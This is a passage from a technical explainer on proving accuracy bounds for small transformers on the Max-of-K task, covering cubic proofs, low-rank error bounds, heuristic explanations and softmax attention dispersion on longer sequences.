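to its count of correct sequences, where k is the number of positions and C(k−1, c) is the number of ways to choose c of the k−1 positions before the last. Each chosen position can hold any of the n passing tokens independently, because mixtures of passing tokens are safe. When c is 0 there is no third token, and the algorithm adds a single sequence if its test succeeds. At the end it divides the count by the number of possible inputs.

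For example, let m be 40, q be 10 and c be 2. The third token has 40 candidates, from 0 to 39. If all of them pass, the algorithm adds 3 × 40², or 4,800 sequences. If only candidate 39 fails, it adds 3 × 39², or 4,563, so that one failed test lowers the count by 237. If every test in the run succeeded, the counts would add up to 64⁴.

In his early seminar slides, Gross puts the number of cases at 1,048,576, an upper limit equal to v³k for v = 64 tokens and k = 4 positions. Since neither q nor t′ can exceed m, the proof needs only 178,816 tests, about one for every 94 inputs. Each test takes a number of steps proportional to k, so the whole proof takes on the order of v³k² steps.

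Gross told Filan that he began with a limit on computation, such as one cubic in the vocabulary size, and then chose which cases to distinguish at each point in the proof. A cubic limit allows a split by last token, largest token and either third token or wrong answer, but not by all four at once. For tests with a third token, the algorithm therefore finds in advance the largest lead that any wrong answer could get from the direct path, and does the same for each token the head might attend to. It adds up these values even when they come from different wrong answers. The test is still sound because the sum can overstate the lead of any single wrong answer but never understate it.

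### The certified accuracy and its price

For K = 4, the table compares the cubic proof with the baseline, the brute-force proof described earlier, which runs the model on every input. The accuracies are means over the 151 models, with standard deviations, and d is the dimension of the model's vectors.

| | Brute force | Cubic proof |
|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 0.9992 ± 0.0015 | 0.9531 ± 0.0087 |
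| Order of the cost | v^(k+1) k d | v³k² |
| Estimated operations | 2^47 | 2^25 |
| Unexplained dimensions | 2^30 | 2^14 |

The last row is a measure that Gross and colleagues introduce for how much of the model a proof treats as a black box. It counts the numbers someone would still have to look up if the structure the proof assumes were correct. For brute force, these are the 64 output logits for each of the 16.8 million inputs. For the cubic proof, they are the 12,800 entries of the five tables.

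According to the table, brute force takes about four million times as many operations as the cubic proof. The estimate for brute force looks high, though, because it implies about eight million operations per input for a model with 8,320 weights. One run of the model takes roughly 2^16 multiplications and additions, which would bring the brute-force total down to about 2^40. Brute force would still take more than 30,000 times as many operations as the cubic proof.

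It may be fairer to compare the cubic proof with a partial brute-force run. As Gross pointed out to Filan, running a perfectly accurate model on half the inputs proves an accuracy of at least 50%, so the bound from brute force rises in proportion to the computation used. With 2^25 operations, one could run the model on about 500 inputs at most, which would prove an accuracy of 0.003%. The cubic proof certifies 95% with the same number of operations. Its advantage grows with the length of the list, because each extra position multiplies the computation needed for brute force by more than 64 but only slightly increases the computation needed for the cubic proof.

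Gross's early slides give a higher certified accuracy for the cubic proof, 98.4%, on a model whose true accuracy is 99.73%. The 95.31% figure comes from the version of the paper that Gross and colleagues posted in December 2024. Differences between models are unlikely to explain the drop, because 98.4% is more than three standard deviations above the later mean.

An error in the code may be the reason. In the Topos slides by Gross and colleagues, the function that computes the attention weights gives the copies of the third token the weight that belongs to the last position, or zero if the last token is the maximum. This error is more serious than the two described earlier. For example, in the sequence 39, 39, 39, 40, all three copies of 39 would get zero weight, so the calculation would leave out the harm they do. The result is therefore not a valid lower bound and will usually be too high.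 The pseudocode in the paper weights every position separately and doesn't contain this error. It is unclear whether the early figure of 98.4% came from the same code.

### Where the missing points go

The certified accuracy is 4.6 percentage points below the true accuracy, which means an average model gets about 773,000 sequences right that the proof doesn't cover. Most of this gap probably comes from two shortcuts: searching separately for the worst wrong answer, and using pure sequences to judge mixed ones.

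The first shortcut matters most when the third token is just below the maximum. In the sequence 39, 39, 40, 10, for example, the average slope of the trained models gives 40 3.44 times as much attention as each copy of 39, and gives 10 practically none. The weight of 40 is 0.63, and the two copies of 39 together get 0.37.

We check two wrong answers: 39, and whichever one comes closest when the head attends to 40. The diagonal of EVOU is on average 21.68 above the other entries in its row, so attending to 40 puts 39 behind by about 21.7, and attending to 39 puts it ahead by the same amount. The weighted average is −5.7. For the other answer, Gross and colleagues find that in the seed-123 model even the closest one is typically at least 7 behind, so we assume 7. If attending to 39 favours neither this answer nor 40, the weighted average is −4.4. The direct path would have to add more than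 4 to make the model wrong.

The algorithm, however, combines the −7 from one wrong answer with the +21.7 from the other. The result is 0.63 × (−7) + 0.37 × 21.7, or about +3.5, so the test fails even though no single wrong answer has this lead. If the third token is 38 instead of 39, the weight of 40 rises to 0.86 and the same calculation gives −2.9, which leaves some room for the direct path.

The second shortcut makes the algorithm give up more sequences. When the test with two copies of 39 fails, the algorithm removes 39 from the list of passing tokens for that combination of m, q and c. It therefore also gives up the sequence 39, 5, 40, 10, in which 39 occurs only once and 40 has a weight of 0.77. Theorem 7 guarantees that a mixture is safe if its pure versions are safe, but it doesn't cover a mixture when one of the pure versions fails.

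A simple count suggests that this accounts for nearly the whole gap. Suppose the tests fail exactly when the maximum occurs once and the third token is one below it. The algorithm then fails to certify every sequence with a single maximum in which the next lower integer appears before the last position. There are 756,063 of these, or 4.5% of all inputs, which would give a certified accuracy of 95.5%, close to the reported mean of 95.3%. The algorithm directly tests fewer than 1% of these sequences, those in which every position before the last holds either the maximum or the same third token. The rest go uncertified because a test failed on some other sequence. This rough estimate uses average slopes and typical harms. In a real model, some of these tests will succeed, and some tests with a third token two or more below the maximum will fail.

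The remaining sources of loss are smaller. The model's actual mistakes account for 0.08 percentage points. The worst-case treatment of PVOU adds little to the lead of any wrong answer. The ordering of the tokens matters more, because a case fails if either of the two extreme orderings fails, and the algorithm then certifies none of the orderings in between.

Testing each wrong answer separately within each case would repair the first shortcut. The number of operations would then grow with v⁴, which exceeds the cubic limit, but for K = 4 it would be about 2^27 by a direct count, still thousands of times fewer than brute force. In the example above, both wrong answers would then score lower than the correct one, and the case would pass as long as the direct path added less than 4.

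Where the loss occurs also matters for anyone who wants a guarantee for different inputs. The algorithm bounds each group of sequences separately, then adds the bounds together, assuming all inputs are equally likely. As Gross told Filan, the same proof works for another distribution if one changes the groups' weights, but the bound may be much worse. For example, if the inputs were lists of nearby integers in which the maximum usually occurred once, with the next lower integer beside it, the cubic proof wouldn't cover most of them, even if the model answered nearly all of them correctly.

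## Bounding the gap without computing the full matrix

All the bounds so far require multiplying the embedding, query and key matrices to get the full EQKE matrix, then searching its 4,096 entries for the smallest gaps. The singular values suggest that this matrix holds very little information, since two lists of 64 numbers, one for the queries and one for the keys, reproduce it almost exactly. It might be possible to use this structure to prove a bound on the gaps without doing the multiplication.

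Avoiding the full matrix hardly matters for 64 tokens. When Filan asked what was wrong with just multiplying the matrices, Gross agreed that the amount of computation is tolerable even for a vocabulary of 50,000. Networks with nonlinear steps between their matrices are harder to handle because their weights don't combine into one table. A proof has to consider all the ways the nonlinear steps might interact, which can take as much computation as running the model on every input. Max-of-K is an easy task on which to practise avoiding that computation.

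### Splitting the matrix in two

A matrix has rank one if all its rows are multiples of a single row. Each term of a singular value decomposition has rank one. In the seed-123 model, the first singular value of EQKE is just over 7,440 and the second is just under 15. The first term is built from one number per row and one number per column. Gross and colleagues call the column numbers the "size direction", because they grow with the key token, and the row numbers the "query direction".

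Let L be a low-rank part of EQKE that is cheap to compute exactly, and let R be everything else, so that EQKE = L + R. Suppose that no two entries in row q of R differ by more than ε_q. Then, for query q, the largest token m leads a rival k by a logit gap of at least

(L[q, m] − L[q, k] − ε_q) / √32

The program computes the gaps as if L were the whole matrix, then subtracts the same allowance from every gap in the row. This is sound for any choice of L.

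When L has a single rank-one term, the row difference is σ·x_q·(y_m − y_k), where σ is the singular value, x_q is the query's number and y_k is the key's number. The query numbers are all positive, so the tokens rank in the same order for every query. One pass through the 64 key numbers therefore finds the highest-scoring alternative to each token for all queries.

Finding ε_q is harder, because computing R by subtracting L from EQKE would require the full table. Gross and colleagues instead split each of the two embedding matrices, E_q and Ē, into two rank-one pieces and a remainder, and split Q and K each into one rank-one piece and a remainder. Multiplying everything out gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 products. Any product that contains a rank-one piece has rank at most one, so 35 of the products take little compute, and their sum is L. The other product, R, multiplies the four remainders. The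 program still fills in a 64 × 64 table for L, but the work for each entry no longer grows with the dimension d.

### Bounding the leftover product

Gross and colleagues also multiplied out R so they could compare their bounds with the exact values. In the seed-123 model, entries in the same row of R differ by at most 1.85, and no entry is much larger than 1 in absolute value. An ideal method would prove a limit of 1.85 from the four leftover matrices without computing their product.

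One approach uses singular values. The largest singular value of a matrix, σ₁, is the most by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. Take the vector with 1 in position i, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, which has length √2. Multiplying R by this vector gives a new vector whose entry for query q is R[q, i] − R[q, j]. The new vector's length is at most √2·σ₁, and no entry of a vector can exceed its length, so

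|R[q, i] − R[q, j]| ≤ √2·σ₁(R)

For seed 123, σ₁(R) is just under 7.6, which gives a bound of 10.7. The bound is nearly six times too large because it allows for all the lengthening to be in one row, whereas in R it is spread over 64 rows.

One can find σ₁(R) without multiplying out the full matrix, but a cruder method bounds it using each factor separately. The largest singular value of a product is at most the product of the factors' largest singular values. For the four leftovers these are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, which multiply to about 30 and give a row-difference bound of about 43. The inequality is exact only if each matrix sends the direction it lengthens most to the direction the next matrix lengthens most. The leftovers don't line up like this, since the true σ₁(R) is about a quarter of this bound on it.

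The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, takes even less computation. It is never smaller than the largest singular value, σ₁, but it is much larger than σ₁ for a matrix that looks like noise, with many singular values of similar size. Each leftover's Frobenius norm is roughly 2.5 to 3 times its σ₁. Four such overestimates multiply to about 60, and the resulting bound is 2,732.

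Gross and colleagues do better with what they call the max row-diff trick. For any two matrices A and B, the row difference of the product is

(AB)[r, i] − (AB)[r, j] = the sum over k of A[r, k] × (B[k, i] − B[k, j])

Let the spread of row k of B be its largest entry minus its smallest. No difference within that row can exceed the spread, so the sum is at most

the sum over k of |A[r, k]| × (spread of row k of B)

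The program computes the spreads once and uses them for every row of A, so the amount of computation is proportional to the number of entries in A and B. The largest result over all rows r is the bound in the paper's Theorem 21.

The trick can give a loose bound because it accounts for the size of the numbers but not for cancellation between them. For example, suppose B has two rows, both equal to (0, 3), so that each has a spread of 3. If a row of A is (1, 1), the corresponding row of AB is (0, 6), and the bound of 6 is exact. If the row of A is (1, −1), the row of AB is (0, 0), but the bound is still 6.

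R is a product of four matrices, so Gross and colleagues multiply some of them together until two are left, then apply the trick to that pair. This gives a bound of 7.94, better than the 10.7 from the singular values of the whole product. First removing two rank-one pieces from each of the four matrices lowers the bound to 5.67. Subtracting the average row of A before applying the trick made almost no difference, because the rank-one pieces they had already removed contained nearly all of the average.

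The trick also works recursively. Starting from the spreads of the last matrix, the program can work backwards through the other three without multiplying any two matrices. The computation required is then proportional to the number of weights, but the bound rises to 97. Gross told Filan that a proof of this length is potentially the shortest one could hope for.

| Method (seed 123) | Bound on row differences in R | Order of the cost | Token steps lost |
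|---|---|---|---|
| Exact value from the full product | 1.85 | v²d | 0.3 |
| Row-difference trick, two pieces removed from every factor | 5.67 | vd² | 0.8 |
| Row-difference trick | 7.94 | vd² | 1.2 |
| √2 × largest singular value of the product | 10.7 | vd² | 1.6 |
| √2 × product of the factors' largest singular values | 43 | vd² | 6 |
| Recursive row-difference trick | 97 | vd | 14 |
| √2 × product of the factors' Frobenius norms | 2,732 | vd | 396 |

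The bounds come from Gross and colleagues. The last column, which is not theirs, gives each bound divided by √32 to turn it into a logit gap, and then by 1.22, the average increase in score per token step in the seed-123 model. With a loss of 0.8 steps, for instance, a token three steps above its rivals gets the guarantee that a token 2.2 steps above them would get with the exact table. The Frobenius bound is useless because the whole vocabulary spans only 63 steps.

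The softmax gap inequality converts these losses into guaranteed attention weights. Suppose the largest token appears once and the other three tokens are three steps below it. With the average slope and no error, the largest token gets a weight of 0.93. Subtracting 5.67 from the row difference reduces the guaranteed weight to 0.83, subtracting 10.7 reduces it to 0.66, and subtracting the bound of 43 reduces it to less than 0.01.

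*How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?* (2026) also studies how score errors affect attention. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that changes a model's weights only by low-rank matrices. The paper first removes the average error from each query's scores, which leaves the softmax unchanged. It then proves upper and lower bounds on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, in terms of the combined size of the remaining errors. The lower bound requires the smallest attention weight to be above zero, and it means that an actual error of a given size must change the attention by at least some amount. An allowance such as 7.94 does not imply such a change, because it is only an upper limit on the error, which is actually 1.85.

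### What the shortcuts do to certified accuracy

The low-rank bounds belong to a family of proofs that are faster than the cubic proof. These proofs cover only sequences in which every token other than the maximum is below it by some minimum number of steps. With the exact EQKE, they certify a mean accuracy of 0.702 over the 151 models.

| Treatment of EQKE | Certified accuracy | Order of the cost for this step |
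|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.702 ± 0.033 | v²d |
| Low-rank | 0.675 ± 0.035 | vd² |
| Low-rank, error bounded with singular values only | 0.284 ± 0.072 | vd² |
| Fully quadratic (recursive trick) | 0.316 ± 0.037 | vd |

Replacing the exact table with a low-rank part and a good error bound worsens the result by less than three percentage points, while avoiding all matrix multiplications in this step worsens it by nearly 39.

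Counting sequences helps explain the difference. In about ((65 − g)/64)⁴ of all inputs, the maximum is at least g steps above every other token. Accuracies of 0.702, 0.675 and 0.316 therefore correspond to minimum distances of about 6.4, 7 and 17 steps. By this estimate, the low-rank bound raises the required distance by about half a step and the recursive bound raises it by about 11. Both increases are a little below the 0.8 and 14 steps in the earlier table, which is plausible because that table gives the worst row of one model, whereas the algorithm can subtract a separate allowance for each row. An allowance three times the true error therefore does little harm, because it is still less than one token step.

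The low certified accuracy in the table for singular values alone, 0.284, is weak evidence against using them to bound the error. Gross and colleagues also fit a line to the results of proofs that use the √2·σ₁ bound, and for a typical model it predicts a certified accuracy of about 0.56, twice the figure in the table. The version in the table probably also leaves out another trick, which tightens the sum of the attention and direct-path bounds by treating their average separately. Without that trick, certified accuracy is only 0.349 even with the exact EQKE.

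For the seed-123 model, Gross and colleagues report 0.784 with the low-rank treatment, more than three standard deviations above the mean across all the models. This figure may come from an earlier version of the computation, like the 98.4% for the cubic proof.

None of this reduces the computation the proof needs for a model of this size. Gross and colleagues estimate about 2^22 operations for the low-rank proof and 2^21 for the proof with the exact EQKE. Because d is half of v, replacing v²d with vd² can save at most half the work in this step, and checking the singular value decompositions adds some back. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a dimension of 768, the same replacement would reduce the work in this step by a factor of about 65. It wouldn't reduce the work in the rest of the proof. Gross and colleagues found no efficient way to bound EVOU, the table of what the head copies, so they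 still multiply it out in every version.

Gross and colleagues also use the 151 models to test whether a more accurate description gives a better bound. They measure how close each EQKE is to rank one by the ratio of its first singular value to its second, which averages 620 with a standard deviation of 130. Among proofs that use the √2·σ₁ bound, a higher ratio goes with a higher certified accuracy (R² = 0.41 for a linear fit). The effect is small, since an increase of one standard deviation in the ratio raises certified accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points. For models trained on longer lists with the same vocabulary, R² falls to between 0.22 and 0.37.

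Gross and colleagues take this as a sign that faithful interpretations lead to tighter bounds. Part of the correlation follows from the method itself, because a proof that subtracts an allowance based on the leftover singular values gives a tighter bound when those values are small. The result is more informative about how much other factors matter, since they account for well over half of the variation.

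### Counting what a proof leaves unexplained

A low-rank proof has lower unexplained dimensionality because it uses fewer numbers to describe the model. Gross and colleagues compute this measure by adding up the numbers needed to specify each black box in the proof. For example, a black box that takes one of 64 tokens and returns two real numbers adds 2 × 64 = 128 dimensions.

Treated as a black box, EQKE returns one number for each pair of tokens, which adds 4,096 dimensions. If it had exactly rank one, 128 numbers would be enough, 64 for the query and 64 for the key. The reported counts fall by roughly 4,000, from about 2^13 with the exact table to about 2^12 with the low-rank one, which is consistent with this reduction.

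The count ignores any departure from the assumed structure. That is why the low-rank and fully quadratic proofs have the same unexplained dimensionality, 2^12, although one certifies more than twice the accuracy of the other. Both describe the head the same way and differ only in how tightly they bound the error in that description. A false assumption would also lower the count, and the mistake would show only in the certified accuracy. The measure is rough in other ways too. The count goes back up to 2^13 when the proof also treats the direct-path table EU as nearly rank one, even though this assumes more structure.

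Gross and colleagues find that proofs with more mechanistic understanding tend to give worse bounds overall, but within a class of similar proofs, a more faithful description gives better bounds. They identify this as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses in the combined data. Proofs that assume more structure are generally shorter, and shorter proofs lose more detail, so comparing a long proof with a short one mixes the benefit of understanding with the loss of detail.

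### Why small errors add up

The recursive bound of 97 is 52 times the true value, even though each leftover matrix has only small entries. The path from the query embedding to the key embedding contains three matrix multiplications, so each one overstates the error by a factor of about 3.7 on average. This happens because the bound ignores cancellation, as in the (1, −1) example. Each entry of a product here is a sum of 32 terms. If the terms have similar sizes and random signs, the sum is typically about √32, or 5.7, times the size of one term. A bound that ignores the signs is 32 times the size of one term.

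By the same rough reasoning, a dimension of 768 would allow overstatement by a factor of about 28 for each multiplication, or about 20,000 for three. Gross and colleagues call this the problem of compounding structureless errors and consider it a key obstacle to short proofs about larger models. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors don't build up across a network, and that the only way to show it is to do the calculation.

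In the interview with Filan, Gross gave the simpler example of random vectors, which are almost always nearly perpendicular to each other in high-dimensional space. Confirming this for a given set of vectors means calculating the dot product of every pair, and a faster check that works for any set would require solving open problems in theoretical computer science. One could instead choose the vectors systematically to guarantee small overlaps, but a trained network's weights have no such guarantee.

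The errors in the Max-of-K models are slightly more than noise. Gross and colleagues replaced the entries of the four leftover matrices with random samples from the same distribution, multiplied the matrices, and repeated this 100 times. The largest row difference averaged 1.31 with a standard deviation of 0.13, so the real value of 1.85 is about four standard deviations higher. The real errors are largest when the query and key tokens are both large. Gross and colleagues suggest that training tolerates errors there because a large maximum usually has a wide gap below it.

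Gross told Filan that the methods for bounding these differences seemed specific to Max-of-K at first, but were "exactly the same" in later proofs about modular addition and group operations. A better general technique for bounding matrix errors would therefore improve proofs for many different tasks.

### Estimating the typical error

One response is to give up on worst-case guarantees. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the Max-of-K project, argues for this in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a 2024 post that accompanied the first version of the paper. A proof has to bound the effect of every interaction between the parts of a network, including those that contribute nothing to the behaviour in question. Showing that these interactions are harmless requires proving an absence of structure, which is often very hard even when nobody doubts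 the conclusion. ARC compares this with the digits of π, which look random although no one had proved, when the post appeared, that each digit occurs equally often. ARC concludes that provable guarantees for large neural networks are unworkable as a long-term goal.

ARC's alternative is a heuristic explanation, an estimate that assumes there is no structure except where someone has pointed it out. For π, the estimate is that a tenth of the digits are zeros. Unlike a proof, a heuristic explanation can be revised, so the estimate would change if someone found a pattern in the digits.

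Gabriel Wu wrote such an estimate for the Max-of-K model while visiting ARC. It roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of taking their worst values. ARC reports that it comes much closer to the model's true accuracy than the proven lower bounds do. In the experiment with random matrices, assuming random entries predicts a row difference of 1.31, which is far closer to the true 1.85 than the best proven bound of 5.67. But the prediction is too low, so using it as a limit would give a false guarantee. The shortfall is less than a tenth of a token step and would matter little here, but it could be much larger in a network where training had produced more hidden structure.

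ARC also proposes a single score for explanations, which adds the bits needed to state the explanation to the bits of surprise that remain once it is known. In ARC's example, a logic circuit with eight inputs always outputs TRUE. Without an explanation, the circuit's outputs on all 256 possible inputs amount to 256 bits of surprise. Describing a pattern in the circuit that forces this output takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise. Gross and colleagues have to weigh proof length against tightness in different units, while ARC's score measures both considerations in bits.

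Typical-case methods have made progress since then, mainly for networks that really are random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) calculates the estimate from a multilayer perceptron's random weights instead of running the network on sample inputs. It is still unknown whether such a calculation can even match sampling for very deep networks, or for narrow ones when the estimate has to be extremely precise. The paper identifies trained networks as a key challenge and suggests that handling them will probably require access to the training history to identify the structure in the weights. The leftovers in the Max-of-K models are nearly random, so they are a favourable case for this approach.

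As a different compromise, Filan suggested calculating a random sample of the entries in the product. If all of them are small, one can be confident that most of the others are too. Gross liked the idea but said he had not worked out how to combine such estimates when several paths through a network share the same matrices. Sampling also can't rule out a rare bad entry. If one of the 4,096 entries of R were dangerously large, a random sample of 200 would miss it about 95% of the time.

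Changing the network may be an alternative to weakening the guarantee. At the time of the interview, Gross was advising projects that fine-tune models to suppress the noise until a proof becomes feasible. This might work for weights that do nothing. Other apparent noise comes from parts of the model that do useful work elsewhere, and removing it would damage that work.

### From tokens to features

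For larger models, researchers would also need a way to find the structure automatically. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* tries to build proofs from a crosscoder, a small network that describes another model's internal vectors as combinations of features. Each feature ideally corresponds to a recognisable pattern in the text, and only a few are active at any position. A crosscoder uses one set of feature strengths for all layers, so researchers can follow the same description through the model.

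The proposed proof works one layer at a time. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* bounds the distance between the model's real vector and the crosscoder's reconstruction by

error after layer l ≤ K_l × (error after layer l−1) + transition error of layer l

Here K_l is the layer's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the layer can magnify the distance between two inputs. The transition error is the distance between the layer's output on the reconstructed vector and the crosscoder's prediction for the next layer. The first term compounds errors across layers. If K_l were 3 in four successive layers, an initial error could grow 81-fold, before counting any new errors.

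Part of the transition error comes from features that interact inside a nonlinear step. For a multilayer perceptron, the paper picks the feature that contributes most to each neuron and treats the other contributions as errors. In TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature makes up on average 30% of the total contribution to a neuron. A penalty during the crosscoder's training raises this to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. With a suitable penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in the second layer preserves 63% of the crosscoder's performance there, compared with 10% without the penalty.

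These measurements concern average behaviour. The bounds are informative within a single perceptron layer but vacuous for the full model. Gross had told Filan early in the project that the bounds would almost certainly be vacuous unless the crosscoder had nearly as many features as data points.

The paper decomposes attention scores by writing each position's input vector to the attention layer as the average vector for that position plus a combination of active features. Each score depends on one query vector and one key vector, so it splits into four terms.

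| Query part | Key part | What the term describes |
|---|---|---|
| average | average | how attention depends on position alone |
| average | features | which keys attract attention whatever the query |
| features | average | an effect of the query that is usually similar at all positions, so the softmax mostly cancels it |
| features | features | which combinations of query and key attract attention |

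The Max-of-K head fits this scheme well. Its preference for larger tokens hardly depends on the query, so nearly all of it would fall into the second row. EQKE is nearly rank one for the same reason. A language model's heads may depend much more on the fourth row, where the score is a sum over pairs of active features, and each pair contributes the product of its two feature strengths and a fixed coefficient. These coefficients form a table like EQKE, with features in place of tokens. The crosscoder has 1,536 features, so the table has about 2.4 million entries for each head, roughly a thousandth as many as a token table would have for a vocabulary of 50,000.

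The paper finds the coefficients "quite sparse". In its example, which compares the features active at two positions of one text, one pair interacts much more strongly than any other. This suggests that a short list of feature pairs might describe a head well, as one rank-one term does for the Max-of-K head. A certificate would also need a bound on the combined contribution of the pairs left off the list. With 20 active features at each position, about the number this crosscoder uses, there are 400 pairs. If one pair dominated and each of the others contributed a hundredth as much, the other 399 could add up to about four times its contribution in the worst case. The paper does not prove such a bound and does not yet have a complete proof for an attention layer.

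## How sequence length erodes a fixed gap

All the Max-of-K guarantees so far are for lists of four numbers. In the softmax gap inequality, a* ≥ 1 / (1 + (n−1)e^(−γ)), the term for the other positions, (n−1)e^(−γ), grows with the number of positions n. If the gap γ stays fixed as the list gets longer, the guaranteed weight falls towards zero.

The average slope of the four-token models, 1.236 per token step, illustrates how fast this happens. The second column below assumes that every rival is one step below the maximum. The third column gives the number of whole steps that would guarantee a weight of 0.9.

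| Positions | Guaranteed weight with a one-step gap | Steps needed for a weight of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.53 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 4 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 8 |

These figures are only an illustration. A four-token model can't process 20 tokens, because its positional matrix has four rows. Gross and colleagues trained separate models for longer lists, and those models may have different slopes.

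For long lists, the guaranteed weight falls roughly as 1/n, but the gap needed to prevent this grows slowly. Doubling the number of rivals raises the required gap in the inverse formula by only ln 2, or about 0.69, which is just over half a token step at this slope.

The worst case is also unusual, because the weight drops to 0.15 at 20 positions only if the other 19 all hold the number just below the maximum. If all the numbers are different, the others are at least one step, two steps, three steps and so on below the maximum. Their terms in the denominator then sum to at most 1/(e^1.236 − 1), or 0.41, and the maximum gets a weight of at least 0.71 however long the list is.

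*Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for scores that drop by at least γ with each position of distance from the favoured one. The weight missing from the favoured position is then at most 2e^(−γ)/(1+e^(−γ)), which doesn't depend on n. But such scores have to keep falling as the sequence gets longer, and in Max-of-K they can't, because any list of more than 64 numbers must repeat some.

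### Bounded scores force every weight down

A falling guarantee doesn't prove that the actual weights fall. That takes an upper bound. Suppose that at every length all of a query's scores lie between a lowest value L and a highest value H, and let δ = H − L be the spread. The numerator of any weight is at most e^H, and the denominator has n terms of at least e^L each, so no weight exceeds e^δ/n. By the same argument with L and H swapped, no weight is less than e^(−δ)/n. Every weight therefore shrinks at the rate 1/n. Keeping the position's own term separate in the denominator gives a slightly better upper limit:

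a ≤ e^δ / (e^δ + n − 1)

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove the 1/n result and call the effect dispersion. Their main theorem extends it to multi-layer transformers whose input vectors come from a finite set and whose heads each attend to the whole sequence. For any ε above zero, there is a length at which every weight in a head is below ε. This holds at any temperature θ above zero, where θ divides the scores before the softmax and is normally 1.

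The main step in the proof is showing that the spread can't grow with n. A finite set of input vectors is bounded. A feedforward layer applies the same continuous function at every position, so its outputs are bounded too. An attention layer outputs weighted averages, which can't lie outside the range of the vectors being averaged, however many there are. After any fixed number of layers, the queries and keys therefore have bounds that don't depend on n, and so do their dot products. Every weight is then below ε once n exceeds e^(δ/θ)/ε.

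A model can avoid this conclusion by breaking one of the assumptions, for instance with position vectors that grow with n or heads that attend only to a fixed window. Rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which most current language models use, don't break the assumptions, because they rotate each query and key by angles proportional to its position, and a rotation doesn't change a vector's length. The theorem concerns only the weight on a single position. If a constant share of the positions hold the right token, their combined weight doesn't have to fall.

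The length at which dispersion becomes severe grows exponentially with the spread. Veličković and colleagues fed a code file of about 4,000 tokens to Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, and found spreads from 2.28 to 14.78 across its heads, with an average of 5.69. By the upper limit above, a head with the average spread can't give any one of 4,000 tokens more than 7% of its attention. For the head with the largest spread, the limit is 99.8% and falls to half only at about 2.6 million tokens. But these spreads come from one text, and another text could contain tokens with more extreme scores.

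Veličković and colleagues also prove that dispersion eventually causes wrong answers. They consider a list with one copy of a larger token and n−1 copies of a smaller one. Once the larger token's weight is too small for the computer's arithmetic to represent, the model gives the same answer as it would for a list containing only the smaller token, so it must be wrong on one of the two lists.

In a head that copies, errors begin at much shorter sequence lengths. In Max-of-K, attending to a rival favours the rival about as strongly as attending to the maximum favours the maximum, so the maximum needs more than half of the attention if we ignore the direct path. When all the other positions hold the same rival, this requires a gap of more than ln(n−1). At the average slope, a one-step gap is large enough for four positions but too small for five.

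### A trained head on longer lists

Veličković and colleagues tested the prediction on a task close to Max-of-K. Each item in a list has a random priority between 0 and 1 and belongs to one of ten classes, and the model has to output the class of the item with the highest priority. The model has a single attention head between two small perceptrons. They trained it on lists of 5 to 16 items, then evaluated it on lists of up to 16,384. The table shows average accuracy over ten training runs. The last column shows accuracy with a remedy they call adaptive temperature.

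| Items | Standard softmax | Adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 64 | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| 256 | 81.3% | 82.1% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 4,096 | 22.6% | 24.9% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

At 16,384 items, the standard model is barely better than guessing, which would give 10% accuracy. Plots show that attention is sharply focused on the right item at the training lengths but nearly uniform on the longest lists.

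The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a fixed gap, though, because adding items increases the number of competing items and also shrinks the gap between the top two. Among n random priorities, the highest exceeds the second highest by 1/(n+1) on average, which is 0.059 for 16 items and 0.001 for 1,024. In Max-of-K, by contrast, different integers always differ by at least 1.

Adaptive temperature divides the scores by a θ below 1 when attention is spread out, which multiplies every gap by 1/θ. Veličković and colleagues calculate θ from the entropy of the attention weights, which measures how evenly the head spreads its attention. To find the formula, they collected inputs on which the right item didn't get the highest score, found the temperature that gave the right item the most weight on each input, and fitted a curve to the results. The method needs no retraining on this task. It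 helps most at 1,024 items, where it adds 3.9 percentage points.

A temperature of zero would put all the attention on the item with the highest score. Veličković and colleagues advise against this because on long lists the wrong item is more likely to have the highest score. Lowering the temperature makes a positive gap larger, but it can't make a negative gap positive.

The adaptive-temperature formula multiplies the gaps by at most about 2.4, so the scores stay bounded and the theorem still applies. The paper acknowledges this and calls the remedy ad hoc. Adaptive temperature improved Gemma 2B on nearly all of 30 algorithmic tasks, but only when the model was fine-tuned with it in place.

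### Constructed heads whose gap grows with length

Researchers who build transformers by hand to prove what the architecture can compute face the same problem. Yang and colleagues trace it to a lemma that Michael Hahn published in 2020. If a softmax transformer has fixed weights, bounded position vectors and layers that can't magnify small differences without limit, changing one input token changes any output by at most an amount inversely proportional to the input length. A construction can avoid this limit only by dropping one of these conditions or rescaling the attention scores as the input gets longer.

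Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, choose rescaling for a transformer that decides whether a string of bits starts with 1. Its head gives the first bit a score of c and every other position a score of 0, so the first bit's weight is e^c/(e^c + n − 1). In one version, the other positions contribute nothing to the output, so the answer is always right, but the model's confidence falls as n grows. In another, the other bits also contribute, and the answer is reliable only if c is greater than ln(n−1), the same threshold as for copying in Max-of-K.

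Chiang and Cholak suggest that training produces something like the second version, with a c just large enough for the lengths in the training data. Transformers they trained on strings of length 10 did hardly better than guessing on strings of length 1,000. Models trained on strings of length 300 did better but still made mistakes. After they changed the architecture to multiply every attention score by ln n, models trained at each of these lengths reached perfect accuracy at length 1,000.

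This scaling turns a gap of g into g·ln n, so the guaranteed weight becomes

1 / (1 + (n−1)n^(−g))

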